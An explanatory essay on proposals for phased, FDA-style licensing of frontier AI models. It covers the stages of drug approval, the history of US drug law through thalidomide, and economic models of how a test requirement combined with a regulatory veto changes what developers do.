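# Phased licensing of frontier AI on the model of drug trials

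## What do these proposals borrow from drug approval?

Phased licensing of frontier AI is a proposed form of regulation in which a developer would release its most capable models in stages, and a public authority would judge the evidence at each stage before allowing the next. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Developers would legally need a government license to train such a model, release it, or both. The proposals are modeled mostly on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States.

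Scholars of regulation call the FDA's method approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product before some further activity, such as selling it, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. A liquor license doesn't meet this definition because it requires no experiment.

"An FDA for AI" usually means applying this method to frontier models. The developer would run prescribed tests, give the results to an agency, and keep the model off the market until the agency agreed, with the burden of proof on the developer throughout. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, asked Congress for roughly that in 2023. A more detailed version is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper that recommends notice to regulators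 of large training runs, approval before a model reaches the market, and incident reports afterwards. Others have borrowed much less, such as a federal advisory committee on AI that took from the FDA only its system for collecting reports of side effects. Carpenter and Ezell complain that most of the borrowing has relied on "vague metaphors". That seems fair, since a legislator can't tell from the slogan alone whether to copy the phases, the veto, the reports or all of them.

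### The path of a new drug

A drug begins as one of tens of thousands of candidate compounds. The sponsor, the firm that submits the drug to the FDA, first tests candidates in the laboratory and in animals. According to *Drug Approval*, an FDA teaching case about a fictional company, this stage aims to find out whether the compound is reasonably safe to try in people and whether it acts on the disease enough to justify the money. For the diabetes drug in the case, the minimum includes short-term toxicity studies in two animal species. These studies are usually small, according to Biotility, a University of Florida program. Together with discovery, they take three to six years.

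Most compounds that enter animal testing never reach people, though the FDA gives no percentage. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 systematic review of treatments for acute injuries, found evidence that 251 of 1,257 rodent studies (20%) had led to human trials. This figure is a rough guide at best, because it covers one field and counts studies rather than drugs.

Before giving the compound to people, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the animal data, manufacturing information and trial plans. The FDA has 30 days to review it and can stop the trial by ordering a clinical hold. *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, describes such holds as rare. A separate panel, the institutional review board, checks the study design and consent forms.

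In Phase I, researchers look for the dose that people can tolerate and for acute side effects. According to the FDA, these trials enroll 20 to 100 subjects, mostly healthy volunteers, and last several months. Cancer drugs are tested in patients instead. About 70% of drugs move on to Phase II, in which up to several hundred people with the disease take the drug for several months to two years. Researchers gather more safety data and early signs of effect, but the FDA states that studies of this size cannot show whether the drug benefits patients. Researchers mainly use them to design the next trials. About 33% of drugs in Phase II move on to Phase III.

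In Phase III, the sponsor tries to prove that the drug works. This phase involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It also yields most of the safety data, since a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand will probably not appear among 80 volunteers. The FDA estimates that 25 to 30% of drugs move on from this phase.

That last figure is uncertain. AbbVie, a drug company, gives 63% for Phase I and 31% for Phase II, close to the FDA's numbers, but 58% for Phase III, and adds that about 90% of the resulting applications win approval. Together, AbbVie's rates imply that about one in ten drugs that enter Phase I is approved. At the FDA's rates, only six or seven in a hundred get past Phase III. The two may count different things, since the FDA does not specify whether its "next phase" after Phase III means an application or a product on the market. The agency's teaching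 case puts the share of drugs that reach Phase III at only 9%, which fits neither set of rates unless the count starts before Phase I. Success rates also vary by disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, puts the chance of a cancer drug passing all three phases below 5%. Whichever source is right, roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

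Phase lengths need careful comparison because a phase often contains more than one trial. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, gives averages of 1.7 trials in Phase I, 2.0 in Phase II and 2.8 in Phase III, each lasting 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years respectively. The Phase I figure is well above the "several months" that the FDA gives for a Phase I study. The FDA allows six to seven years for all human trials.

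A drug's sponsor must wait for the FDA before the first human trial and before sale, but not between phases. After the first IND review, the sponsor sends the FDA its plan for Phase II, on which the agency "may or may not have comments". The sponsor need not follow the FDA's suggestions as long as its trials meet federal standards, though the agency can halt a trial that looks dangerous. A law that required a new license at every phase of an AI model's release would be stricter in form than the drug system it copies.

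If Phase III succeeds, the sponsor files a new drug application (NDA). It must include reports on all studies, from the animal data onward, and according to the FDA's *Step 4*, it is meant to demonstrate that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use in the population studied. In the teaching case, the agency asks for at least two controlled trials and accepts one only in certain cases, such as a rare disease. Reviewers read the file, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, but nobody takes the drug for this step. A decision on a complete application takes 6 to 10 months; for a new molecule, the total from submission is 12 months, or 8 under priority review. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports 46 new drugs approved that year, compared with about 50 a year from 2018 to 2024.

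The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a specific disease or use, rather than declaring it safe in general. It also agrees with the company on a label that explains how to use the drug and what its risks are. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, explains that doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the company may not promote it for them. For riskier drugs, the FDA can restrict use to hospitals, require special training for prescribers, or require every patient to be entered in a registry.

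Monitoring then continues for as long as the drug stays on the market. Phase IV studies enroll several thousand patients, companies report adverse events, and the FDA can change the label or withdraw the drug. This part of the system works less well than the rest. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008 which found that, five years later, sponsors had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. A firm has less reason to finish studies quickly once its product is on sale, and any AI scheme that released models first and studied them later would have the same problem.

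### The AI counterparts

The table shows these steps alongside their usual AI counterparts. These counterparts come mainly from *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* and from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which relied mostly on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices and software. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is an evaluation in which testers try to provoke harmful behavior.

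| Drug step | Subjects, length and share passing | Usual AI counterpart | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Small studies; 3–6 years with discovery; most candidates fail | Test training runs; the developer's own evaluations | A failed drug sits on a shelf; a thief can copy and run an unreleased model |
| IND | No subjects yet; 30-day review; holds rare | Notice to a regulator before a large training run | Notice carries no power to refuse, and it comes before the product exists |
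| Phase I | 20–100 people; several months; 63–70% | Red-teaming by outside experts | No equivalent of a tolerable dose |
| Phases II and III | Up to several hundred, then 300–3,000 patients; up to 2 years, then 1–4; 31–33%, then 25–58% | Outside audits; sandbox trials in real-world conditions; limited release | The loosest match: no settled outcome to measure |
| NDA | No new subjects; 6–12 months; about 90% | Approval gate before general release | No settled standard of sufficient evidence |
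| Indication and label | One stated use and population | Model documentation; approval of particular uses by sector agencies | A general-purpose model has no single use |
| Monitoring after sale | Several thousand patients in Phase IV; no fixed length | Incident reports; suspension or withdrawal | Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are public |

The early rows match fairly well. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* also finds substantial overlap there, but nothing in AI development that corresponds to controlled trials in people. It places the public beta of ChatGPT beside Phase IV, the studies that run after a drug is approved. On that reading, ordinary users get a new chatbot without the years of trials and the government decision that come before ordinary patients get a new drug. Phased licensing is an attempt to add the missing trial stages. A limited release to chosen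 customers would serve as one only if someone had decided beforehand what to measure and which result would stop the rollout.

### Approval compared with registration, disclosure, audits and conformity assessment

People debating AI regulation sometimes confuse licensing with several milder rules. Registration requires a firm to tell an authority that it, or its product, exists. Disclosure requires it to hand over or publish information, which may include test results. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report safety test results to the government, but this duty did not make release depend on government approval. In an audit, an examiner checks a product or a firm's conduct against some standard. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants independent audits to inform the approval decision. On its own, though,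 an audit only produces a finding, which the firm may be free to ignore.

The EU's AI Act relies on conformity assessment, which is harder to classify. Once the relevant rules apply, the provider of a high-risk AI system will have to establish before deployment that it conforms to set standards. This controls entry to the market, and the Ada Lovelace Institute treats it as equivalent to an approval gate for high-risk applications. Carpenter and Ezell class it as a different way of regulating entry, outside approval regulation. Their narrower usage suits this subject better, because an FDA official weighs the trial data and can refuse a drug whose benefits do not outweigh its risks, even if the sponsor followed every rule. A product can pass a conformity assessment and still be dangerous if the standards overlook a risk. The EU procedure also applies to high-risk applications, whereas most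 FDA-style proposals for AI would apply to the underlying model.

These tools can be used together. Besides approving drugs, the FDA registers experimental drugs, inspects factories, collects adverse event reports and regulates advertising, and Carpenter and Ezell stress that approval regulation is normally combined with such tools. They single out the link between testing and the power to refuse approval. An agency has grounds to dictate how firms run their tests because it needs the results to make its decision.

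### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

Drug trials look for accidental harm to the person who takes the drug. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA concentrates on risks to life from use of the product and handles wider social harms less well. Proposals for AI consider a wider range of harms. Carpenter and Ezell count the potential for misuse among the defining traits of frontier AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's examples include cybercrime and biological threats. In these cases the victim is someone other than the user, and the model may be working exactly as the user wishes.

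*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* distinguishes safety from security and argues that the AI industry can learn a great deal from drug development about safety but must look elsewhere for security. Drug law does touch on misuse. A new drug application must contain information on the drug's potential for abuse, and the FDA can require special packaging for drugs that pose a serious risk of overdose. But these provisions deal mostly with people who harm themselves, and the paper reports little or no history of drugs under development harming anyone other than their users.

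Phase III subjects in a drug trial are a sample of future patients, so the rate of liver damage among 3,000 of them is a fair guide to the rate among the next 300,000. Testing a model on a sample of ordinary users doesn't give a similar estimate of what one determined attacker might do with it. Trial volunteers also consent to the risk, and patients who bear a drug's side effects usually stand to benefit from the drug. The target of an AI-assisted cyberattack has not consented and gains nothing, which makes the FDA's weighing of benefit against risk harder to apply to AI.

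Biology has one discouraging precedent for testing against misuse. In 2010 the US National Research Council considered whether regulators could predict traits such as virulence well enough to deal with engineered pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation would be impossible in the foreseeable future.

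## How did the United States come to license drugs, and did it take disasters?

Congress built the US system of drug licensing in three steps, in 1906, 1938 and 1962. Under the first law, the government could act only against drugs already on sale. The second made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug, but let them go ahead if the FDA didn't object. The third made them wait for approval. A public scandal preceded each law. This history gives some support to the common view that Congress won't license frontier AI until a model does serious harm, but less than the usual account suggests.

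### The 1906 Act

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels. According to *Part I* of the FDA's official history, a drug had to meet official standards of strength, quality and purity unless the seller disclosed the difference on the label. Sellers also had to list any of eleven dangerous ingredients, such as heroin or cocaine. The government could seize unlawful goods or prosecute the seller, but it had no authority over a drug before it was sold.

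The Act could do little about quack cures. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it didn't cover false claims about what a medicine could treat. Congress amended the law a year later, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud customers, and they lost several cases over egregious products. Even when they won, the penalty could be small. Javorsky writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that Clark Stanley was fined $20 after his famous "snake oil" turned out to be mostly mineral oil.

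Between 1879 and the law's passage, members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills. Harvey Wiley, a government chemist, spent years uniting women's clubs, state officials and medical associations in support of them. Popular accounts credit the law to *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat-packing industry, but another FDA history gives Wiley as much credit as the novel.

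### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

In 1933 the FDA asked for the 1906 Act to be completely replaced, which began a five-year legislative fight, according to the agency's timeline. To win support, the FDA assembled an exhibition of harmful but legal products. The FDA's *Part II* lists an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. A reporter named the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". Despite the exhibition, the bill remained stalled.

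In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had been taking safely as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the firm's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and the firm sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody checked whether it was toxic, and no law required it. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

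The elixir killed more than 100 people that September and October. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA assigned almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the remaining bottles and, with help from local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed. The agency could charge the firm with misbranding because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

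Congress then added a section on new drugs to the stalled bill, and President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. A company now had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, but it didn't need the agency's explicit approval. An application took effect automatically if the FDA failed to act on it within 60 days, as the FDA historian John Swann explains in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* (2012).

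A rule of this kind works only if the regulator has enough staff to read every file in time. By 1962 companies had submitted some 13,000 applications, according to the FDA's *Part III*, yet in 1960 the agency had only twelve or thirteen medical officers to review them, and several of those worked half-time. A colleague would remind each reviewer of the deadline on the fifty-ninth day. At least once, apparently, nobody did, and a drug was cleared by default.

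### Thalidomide

Those staffing details come from Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who recorded an oral history for the FDA. She joined the agency in August 1960. A month later her supervisors gave her an application for Kevadon, a brand of thalidomide, because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy work for a newcomer. German doctors had been prescribing the drug for several years, and companies sold it in over 40 countries, partly as a remedy for morning sickness. The American applicant, the William S. Merrell Company, hoped to have it in pharmacies by Christmas because sedatives apparently sold best then.

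Kelsey worked with a chemist and a second pharmacologist, and all three found faults in the application. The drug looked harmless in animals, but the second pharmacologist questioned how much of it they absorbed. Merrell had included about thirty doctors' reports on patients, and most read more like testimonials than studies. Kelsey returned the application as incomplete within the 60 days. Merrell sent more material, but the reviewers found that inadequate too, and the company had to resubmit again.

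Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time and developed severe, possibly permanent nerve pain in their arms and feet. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. In May she told the company that it seemed to have known about the problem and hadn't openly disclosed it.

Because a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, Kelsey also wondered what nine months of it might do to a fetus. During the war she had studied how drugs cross the placenta, and the FDA's pediatricians were already worried about drugs in newborns. Merrell had studied the drug only in the last part of pregnancy, and it offered to put a warning on the label rather than run another study. Kelsey later said that she hadn't been expecting missing limbs. She held out because Merrell had no evidence that the drug was safe, and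 the law put the burden of proof on Merrell. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her.

On November 30, 1961, Merrell told the FDA that the German manufacturer was taking thalidomide off the market. A German pediatrician and an Australian gynecologist had independently linked it to a wave of babies born with shortened or missing limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Kelsey had kept the application open for about eighteen months by asking for data the company didn't have. She never issued a final refusal, although Javorsky, like many accounts, writes that she "rejected" the drug.

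Swann puts the worldwide toll at 8,000 to 10,000 children with birth defects, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts it above 10,000. The FDA found about 17 cases in the United States, and in about seven of them the families had obtained the drug abroad.

The other ten mothers had received thalidomide from American doctors, as part of what Merrell called a clinical trial. The FDA believed that a few dozen investigators had the drug until April 1962, when it learned that Merrell had supplied more than 1,000 doctors. Merrell had told many of them that approval was close and that they didn't need to keep thorough records. The doctors had given the drug to 15,000 to 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. This was largely legal. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases,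 explains that companies could distribute an investigational drug freely to qualified investigators as long as they labeled it as investigational. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the market, but Merrell still got it to thousands of people by calling the distribution research. A limited release of an AI model could go wrong in the same way if the developer alone decided who counted as a tester.

### The bill that thalidomide revived

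Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, had opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, before Merrell filed its application. He focused on prices because he thought companies were charging enormous markups, and he wanted to change patent law to lower prices. Effectiveness came up almost by accident, when a former drug executive testified that the industry's advertising was misleading and that some of its products didn't work.

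Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961 that also gave the FDA more control over drug trials. The industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some members of his own party opposed it, and the White House was unenthusiastic. The first news of thalidomide did little to help the bill. In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, a cardiologist who had examined affected children in Germany, described the birth defects to Congress, but the press printed only a couple of reports.

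Kefauver's staff then leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page in July. In August President Kennedy gave her a medal. By October he had signed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which according to Kelsey passed unanimously after five or six years of fighting. *50 Years Ago* (Clarke 2012), an anniversary article for the FDA, suggests that the law might never have been proposed without her persistence. The dates rule that out, at least for the original bill, but her story rescued the proposal when it was about to fail.

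The crisis also changed the bill's purpose. *Orphans in the Market* reports that Congress removed most of the provisions on price competition and passed a revised version about safety and effectiveness. Alpha Omega Alpha (2021), a medical society, writes that the result "diverged significantly" from Kefauver's intent. Greene and Podolsky (2012) complain that people remember thalidomide but have forgotten the price hearings. FDA staff who visited the 1,000 doctors found that many patients hadn't known they were taking an experimental drug, and Senator Jacob Javits won a last-minute addition to the bill that required their consent.

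The amendments required a company to show that a drug was safe and to provide substantial evidence that it worked for its intended use. The FDA now had 180 days to decide, and a company could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not responded. The agency also gained control over prescription drug advertising and wider powers to inspect factories and records. Kelsey thought the greatest change was the IND, which the new law and the 1963 regulations required companies to file before the first human trial. Greene and Podolsky trace the phased trial system to the new demand for proof of effectiveness, but it was the FDA that codified the phases.

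Congress also told the FDA to assess the effectiveness of all the drugs already in use that had come onto the market since 1938 with evidence only of safety. Government contractors tested these drugs throughout the 1960s, according to the Neal Museum, and the agency removed ones that didn't work. When an AI licensing law took effect, millions of people would likewise already be using unlicensed models. Legislators could exempt those models or set a deadline for reviewing them.

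### Would AI licensing need a disaster too?

The theory that regulation follows disaster is older than the AI debate. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) describes it as a standard story among scholars of regulation: a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes politicians to act. Without such an event, hardly anyone pays close attention to a law except the firms that stand to lose from it. An older FDA history says that 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" Congress passed a public health bill only after a therapeutic disaster.

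The timing suggests that disasters helped pass both laws. A bill that had been stuck for more than four years became law about eight months after the elixir deaths, and Kefauver's bill became law about three months after the *Post* article. AI licensing has looked similarly stuck. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) blamed a lack of political will and described any premarket enforcement as a distant prospect, although the White House turned to model review in 2026.

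Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped American drug policy more than catastrophe did. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA, which a former agency employee reviews in Asterisk, he argues that they knew what they wanted before each crisis and influenced how the public understood it. The FDA had been seeking the power to approve drugs for some time before 1937. It had also helped to draft the reform bill that was failing in 1962, and Carpenter calls the *Post* story "a carefully timed leak". In both cases the agency had just shown that it could do the job, first by recovering the elixir and then by holding back thalidomide, so Congress had some reason to trust it with more power.

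The review says that the elixir's victims were predominantly African-American men, and that the press largely ignored them until an official report highlighted the death of a young white girl. By The Scientist's count, about a third of the dead were children, so "predominantly men" is doubtful, though the point about press coverage may still hold.

Science and agency practice had also moved ahead of the law. Some drug companies were running randomized controlled trials before 1962. The FDA had already ruled in some cases that a drug couldn't be safe unless it worked, since a useless treatment for a serious disease does harm. Around 1960 its staff began to check the records of doctors who ran trials, and the Justice Department prosecuted one doctor for falsifying them. The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a less friendly review of Carpenter's book, describes officials who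 exploited every chance to expand their influence. That description is compatible with Carpenter's account of the order of events.

Carpenter's evidence shows that the reforms had been in preparation for years and that this preparation shaped the outcome of each crisis. It doesn't show that either law would have passed without a crisis. Herder (2023) takes a similar middle position in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, arguing that drug tragedies have supplied the political will for reform but that too much attention to a single drug can hide the institutional history behind it.

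Outside the usual three cases, some disasters produced no law. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that a drug called dinitrophenol had been blinding and killing people for years and Congress had done nothing. By contrast, Congress passed laws on pesticide residues in 1954, food additives in 1958 and color additives in 1960 that made manufacturers establish the safety of their chemicals. The FDA's *Part III* traces these laws to hearings under Representative James Delaney and mentions no disaster. The account is short and may leave something out, but these laws are probably the best precedent for anyone who hopes to license AI without a catastrophe.

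Thalidomide also shows that the harm that prompts a law can happen in another country. Nearly all the victims lived abroad, and a near miss at home, with a sympathetic official at its center, moved Congress to act. A serious AI accident in another country, or one that a regulator narrowly prevented, might have the same effect.

### The trouble with waiting

A law written in a crisis may be poorly suited to preventing the accident that prompted it, or may be suited to preventing nothing else. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, argues that the FDA would probably have approved thalidomide eventually, even under the 1962 rules. Kelsey's own account gives this some support. By September 1961 she and Merrell were discussing a label that would say nobody knew whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the FDA had accepted such labels before. The news from Germany arrived less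 than three months later. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* goes further and calls the 1938 and 1962 rules "crisis-driven regulatory panic" that committed drug development to animal testing. It points out that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals.

The 1962 law's requirement that drugs be effective came out of Kefauver's hearings, which had nothing to do with thalidomide. These critics are right that it was an odd response to a drug that injured babies, but its origin makes it a poor example of a rule produced by panic. The provisions that did respond to the accident, such as patient consent and control over who received trial drugs, closed gaps that had let Merrell expose thousands of people to thalidomide. Whether the law also slowed the arrival of good new drugs is a separate dispute.

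Nuclear power may be a better example of overreaction. Javorsky argues that after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, regulators made the rules for civilian reactors excessively strict and so limited a clean source of energy. An AI law passed in response to an accident could also be too narrow. After a cyberattack, for example, Congress might require thorough tests of hacking ability but overlook biological weapons.

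The more serious objection to waiting is that a first AI disaster might be irreversible. Both drug disasters ended, because a drug stops causing new harm once people stop taking it. The recall of the elixir may have saved as many as 4,000 lives, according to The Scientist. "How do you recall bytes," Javorsky asks, "when something goes wrong?" Nobody can recover every copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and a pathogen designed with a model's help would keep spreading after the developer shut the model down. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, wants to study the FDA's crises to avoid repeating them.

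That is a strong reason to legislate early, but not a reason to expect that Congress will. Supporters of AI licensing can at least copy the FDA of the 1930s and 1950s, which had draft laws and experienced staff ready when the public began to pay attention. With a bill already written, a near miss might be enough to get it passed. Supporters would probably also lose control of the bill then, as Kefauver did when his bill on drug prices became law without most of its price provisions.

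## Why would a test requirement combined with a veto change what developers do?

A developer that can release a model without approval will keep testing until it is satisfied. Under approval regulation, it must also satisfy a regulator, which will usually want more evidence because much of the harm from a bad release falls on people other than the developer. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that firms in such a system test more than they otherwise would and follow the regulator's specified methods more closely. Most of the system's cost comes from these tests rather than from the agency's decision.

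Since 2004, political scientists and economists have modeled this logic mathematically, mostly for drugs. An example with invented numbers makes the models easier to follow.

### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a safe AI model brings 1 unit of benefit, releasing an unsafe one does 99 units of harm, and keeping a model off the market does neither. A regulator who counts all of the harm should then want odds of at least 99 to 1 that a model is safe, since 99 safe releases would offset one unsafe release. Before any tests, nine in ten such models are safe, so the odds are 9 to 1.

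Safe models pass the available test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 95/30, or about 3.17. The odds start at 9 to 1 and rise to 28.5 to 1 after one pass, about 90 to 1 after two and about 286 to 1 after three, so the regulator needs three passes. The table shows how many of 1,000 models remain after each test if a model is dropped at its first failure.

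| Passes required | Safe models left (of 900) | Unsafe models left (of 100) | Odds that a remaining model is safe | Net value of releasing all that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 9 to 1 | −9,000 |
| 1 | 855 | 30 | 28.5 to 1 | −2,115 |
| 2 | 812 | 9 | 90 to 1 | −79 |
| 3 | 772 | 2.7 | 286 to 1 | +504 |
| 4 | 733 | 0.8 | 905 to 1 | +653 |
| 5 | 696 | 0.2 | 2,866 to 1 | +672 |
| 6 | 662 | 0.1 | 9,075 to 1 | +654 |

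Now suppose that the developer bears only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits or lost customers. An unsafe release costs it 9.9, so it wants odds of at least 9.9 to 1 that a model is safe before releasing it. The starting odds are just below that, and one passed test raises them well above it. If tests are expensive, the developer stops after one. Out of 1,000 models it releases 885, of which 30 are unsafe. Before the cost of testing, the developer gains 558, but everyone together, including the developer, loses 2,115.

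The three-pass rule wrongly approves about 3 of the 100 unsafe models and wrongly refuses 128 of the 900 safe ones. Writers on drug regulation often call these Type I and Type II errors, respectively. A regulator can reduce one kind by accepting more of the other, but only a better test reduces both.

Neither the test requirement nor the veto would be enough alone. Without test results, a regulator with a veto would have to refuse every model, including all 900 safe ones, because the odds that a model is safe would be 9 to 1, far below the required 99 to 1. Three compulsory tests without a veto would work well enough if the model passed all of them. But a failure divides the odds by 14, so two passes and one failure leave them at about 6 to 1, too low even for the developer. The developer would then release the model after one more pass, which raises the odds to 20 to 1, whereas a regulator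 with a veto would require three more passes.

This depends on the tests being independent, meaning that an unsafe model that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. If the tests all miss the same problems, and any model that passes one passes them all, three passes leave the odds at 28.5 to 1. The regulator would then approve models it should refuse.

### A regulator that learns while it waits

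Approval becomes better than refusal at three passes. A regulator that loses nothing by asking for more tests should still continue to five passes, where the net value in the table peaks. Carpenter (2004) makes the general version of this argument in *Protection without Capture*.

In Carpenter's model, an agency updates its estimate of a product's danger as trial results arrive, and decides only when to approve the product. Approval benefits the agency politically, and the benefit grows with the number of patients who want the drug and how well they organize. Approval also harms the agency's reputation in proportion to the danger. Carpenter shows that the agency should hold out for a lower estimate of danger than the one at which the benefit equals the harm, because waiting gives it more information.

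The agency approves when the estimated danger falls to δA − (S²/2σ²)F″. Here A is the payoff from approval, δ the rate at which the agency discounts the future, S the variance of its current estimate and σ the noise in the results. F″ is the curvature of the decision's value as a function of the estimate. While S is large, the agency requires an estimate well below δA, the break-even level. As S shrinks toward zero, the cutoff rises toward δA.

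The agency almost never approves a product quickly, however good it looks at first. It also never approves some products, because it can keep waiting even though it has no formal power to reject them. Frances Kelsey did something close to this with thalidomide.

Carpenter's model assumes that approval is irreversible. An agency can recall a drug, but Carpenter assumes that a recall can't restore the agency's reputation, because the public will already have concluded that it made a bad decision. Nobody can recall an open-weight AI model, so approving one would be literally irreversible, which should make waiting more valuable. Carpenter also assumes that evidence keeps arriving whatever the firm does, but a firm can stop paying for tests, and the regulator then learns nothing more by waiting.

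### Who decides when the testing stops

Suppose each test, including the delay, costs the developer 0.2 times the value of a safe release. After one pass, a second test would add only about 0.19 to the developer's expected payoff, which is less than the test costs, so without a requirement the developer stops after one test. If the regulator requires three passes, the developer expects to spend 0.54 on tests and get back 0.74, so it goes ahead. If the regulator requires five, the developer expects to spend 0.84 and get back 0.69, so it drops the model without running any tests, even though the model is 90% likely to be safe.

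Henry and Ottaviani analyze this conflict in *Research and the Approval Process* (2019). In their model, a firm pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator gains from a good product, loses from a bad one and pays nothing for the research. Both sides see every result as it arrives. The firm stops when the evidence is strong enough to win approval or so weak that more research isn't worth the money. Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing control, which they match to successive periods of American drug law.

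Henry and Ottaviani model the early twentieth century as a firm making a single take-it-or-leave-it request to doctors and patients. The firm stops its research as soon as they would rather accept than refuse, which in the worked example is after three passes.

After 1938 the FDA could ask for more evidence if a firm's first submission didn't satisfy it. An evaluator with this power demands more proof than the break-even level for approval, because the firm pays for the tests. The firm expects approval to take longer and cost more, so it gives up sooner when early results disappoint. As a result, the public gets more evidence about the products that reach approval and less about the rest.

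Since 1962, on their reading, the FDA has in effect committed itself to a standard before the research starts. The best standard for an evaluator to announce in advance is more lenient than the one it would insist on case by case, because a lower standard keeps the firm from giving up. Both sides gain from this commitment. In the example, where each test costs 0.2, the developer would accept a requirement of four passes, spending 0.70 to earn 0.73. But a regulator who has seen four passes will want a fifth, and a developer who expects this won't start testing. The model therefore gets tested only if the regulator makes a binding promise to stop at four. For AI, this is an argument for publishing the required tests and passing scores before a developer starts testing.

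Henry and Ottaviani's comparison of the three arrangements supports licensing only under some conditions. If research is free and delay is harmless, an announced standard produces no errors, while leaving control with the firm produces too many wrongful approvals. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, the ranking largely reverses. The evaluator ignores the firm's costs and potential earnings, so it sets too strict a standard and the firm abandons too many good products.

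This is a good reason to keep tests cheap and fast. It gives less support to unregulated release, because even the most firm-friendly arrangement considered requires the agreement of an evaluator who would suffer from a bad product. A patient deciding whether to take a drug would suffer from a bad one, but the buyer of an AI model often wouldn't, since misuse harms other people. Without a regulator, nobody in the transaction has a reason to insist on odds of 99 to 1.

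### What the firm knows and the regulator doesn't

A developer has worked with its model for months and probably knows its faults better than the regulator does, though the discussion so far has assumed that both have the same information. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models this advantage. The firm starts with a private estimate of its product's quality. It can run up to two tests, each of which costs money and has a public result, and at each point it can instead apply for approval or withdraw. Both the firm and the regulator prefer good products, but the regulator has a higher standard.

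Suppose a firm with a strong product privately expects a quality of 0.30, a firm with a weak one expects 0.20, and the regulator wants at least 0.32. Under the model's rules for updating, one successful test could raise the estimates to 0.36 and 0.27. The regulator would approve the strong product and refuse the weak one, but it can't tell which firm it is dealing with. If half of all firms started with strong products, the average product with one success has an expected quality of about 0.33, so the regulator approves them all, including weak ones it would rather refuse. If only 30% did, the average is 0.31. The regulator then has to turn away some early applicants or make everyone test again, so some good products are refused or delayed.

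The veto still improves the pool of products submitted for approval, because testing and applying cost money and a firm with a poor product may decide that its chances don't justify the expense. Carpenter and Ting find that the regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below the standard. The average approved product often just meets the standard. A regulator that knew what the firm knew and could run its own tests would not approve products below the standard. That is an argument for giving an AI regulator its own testing staff and access to the developer's internal results.

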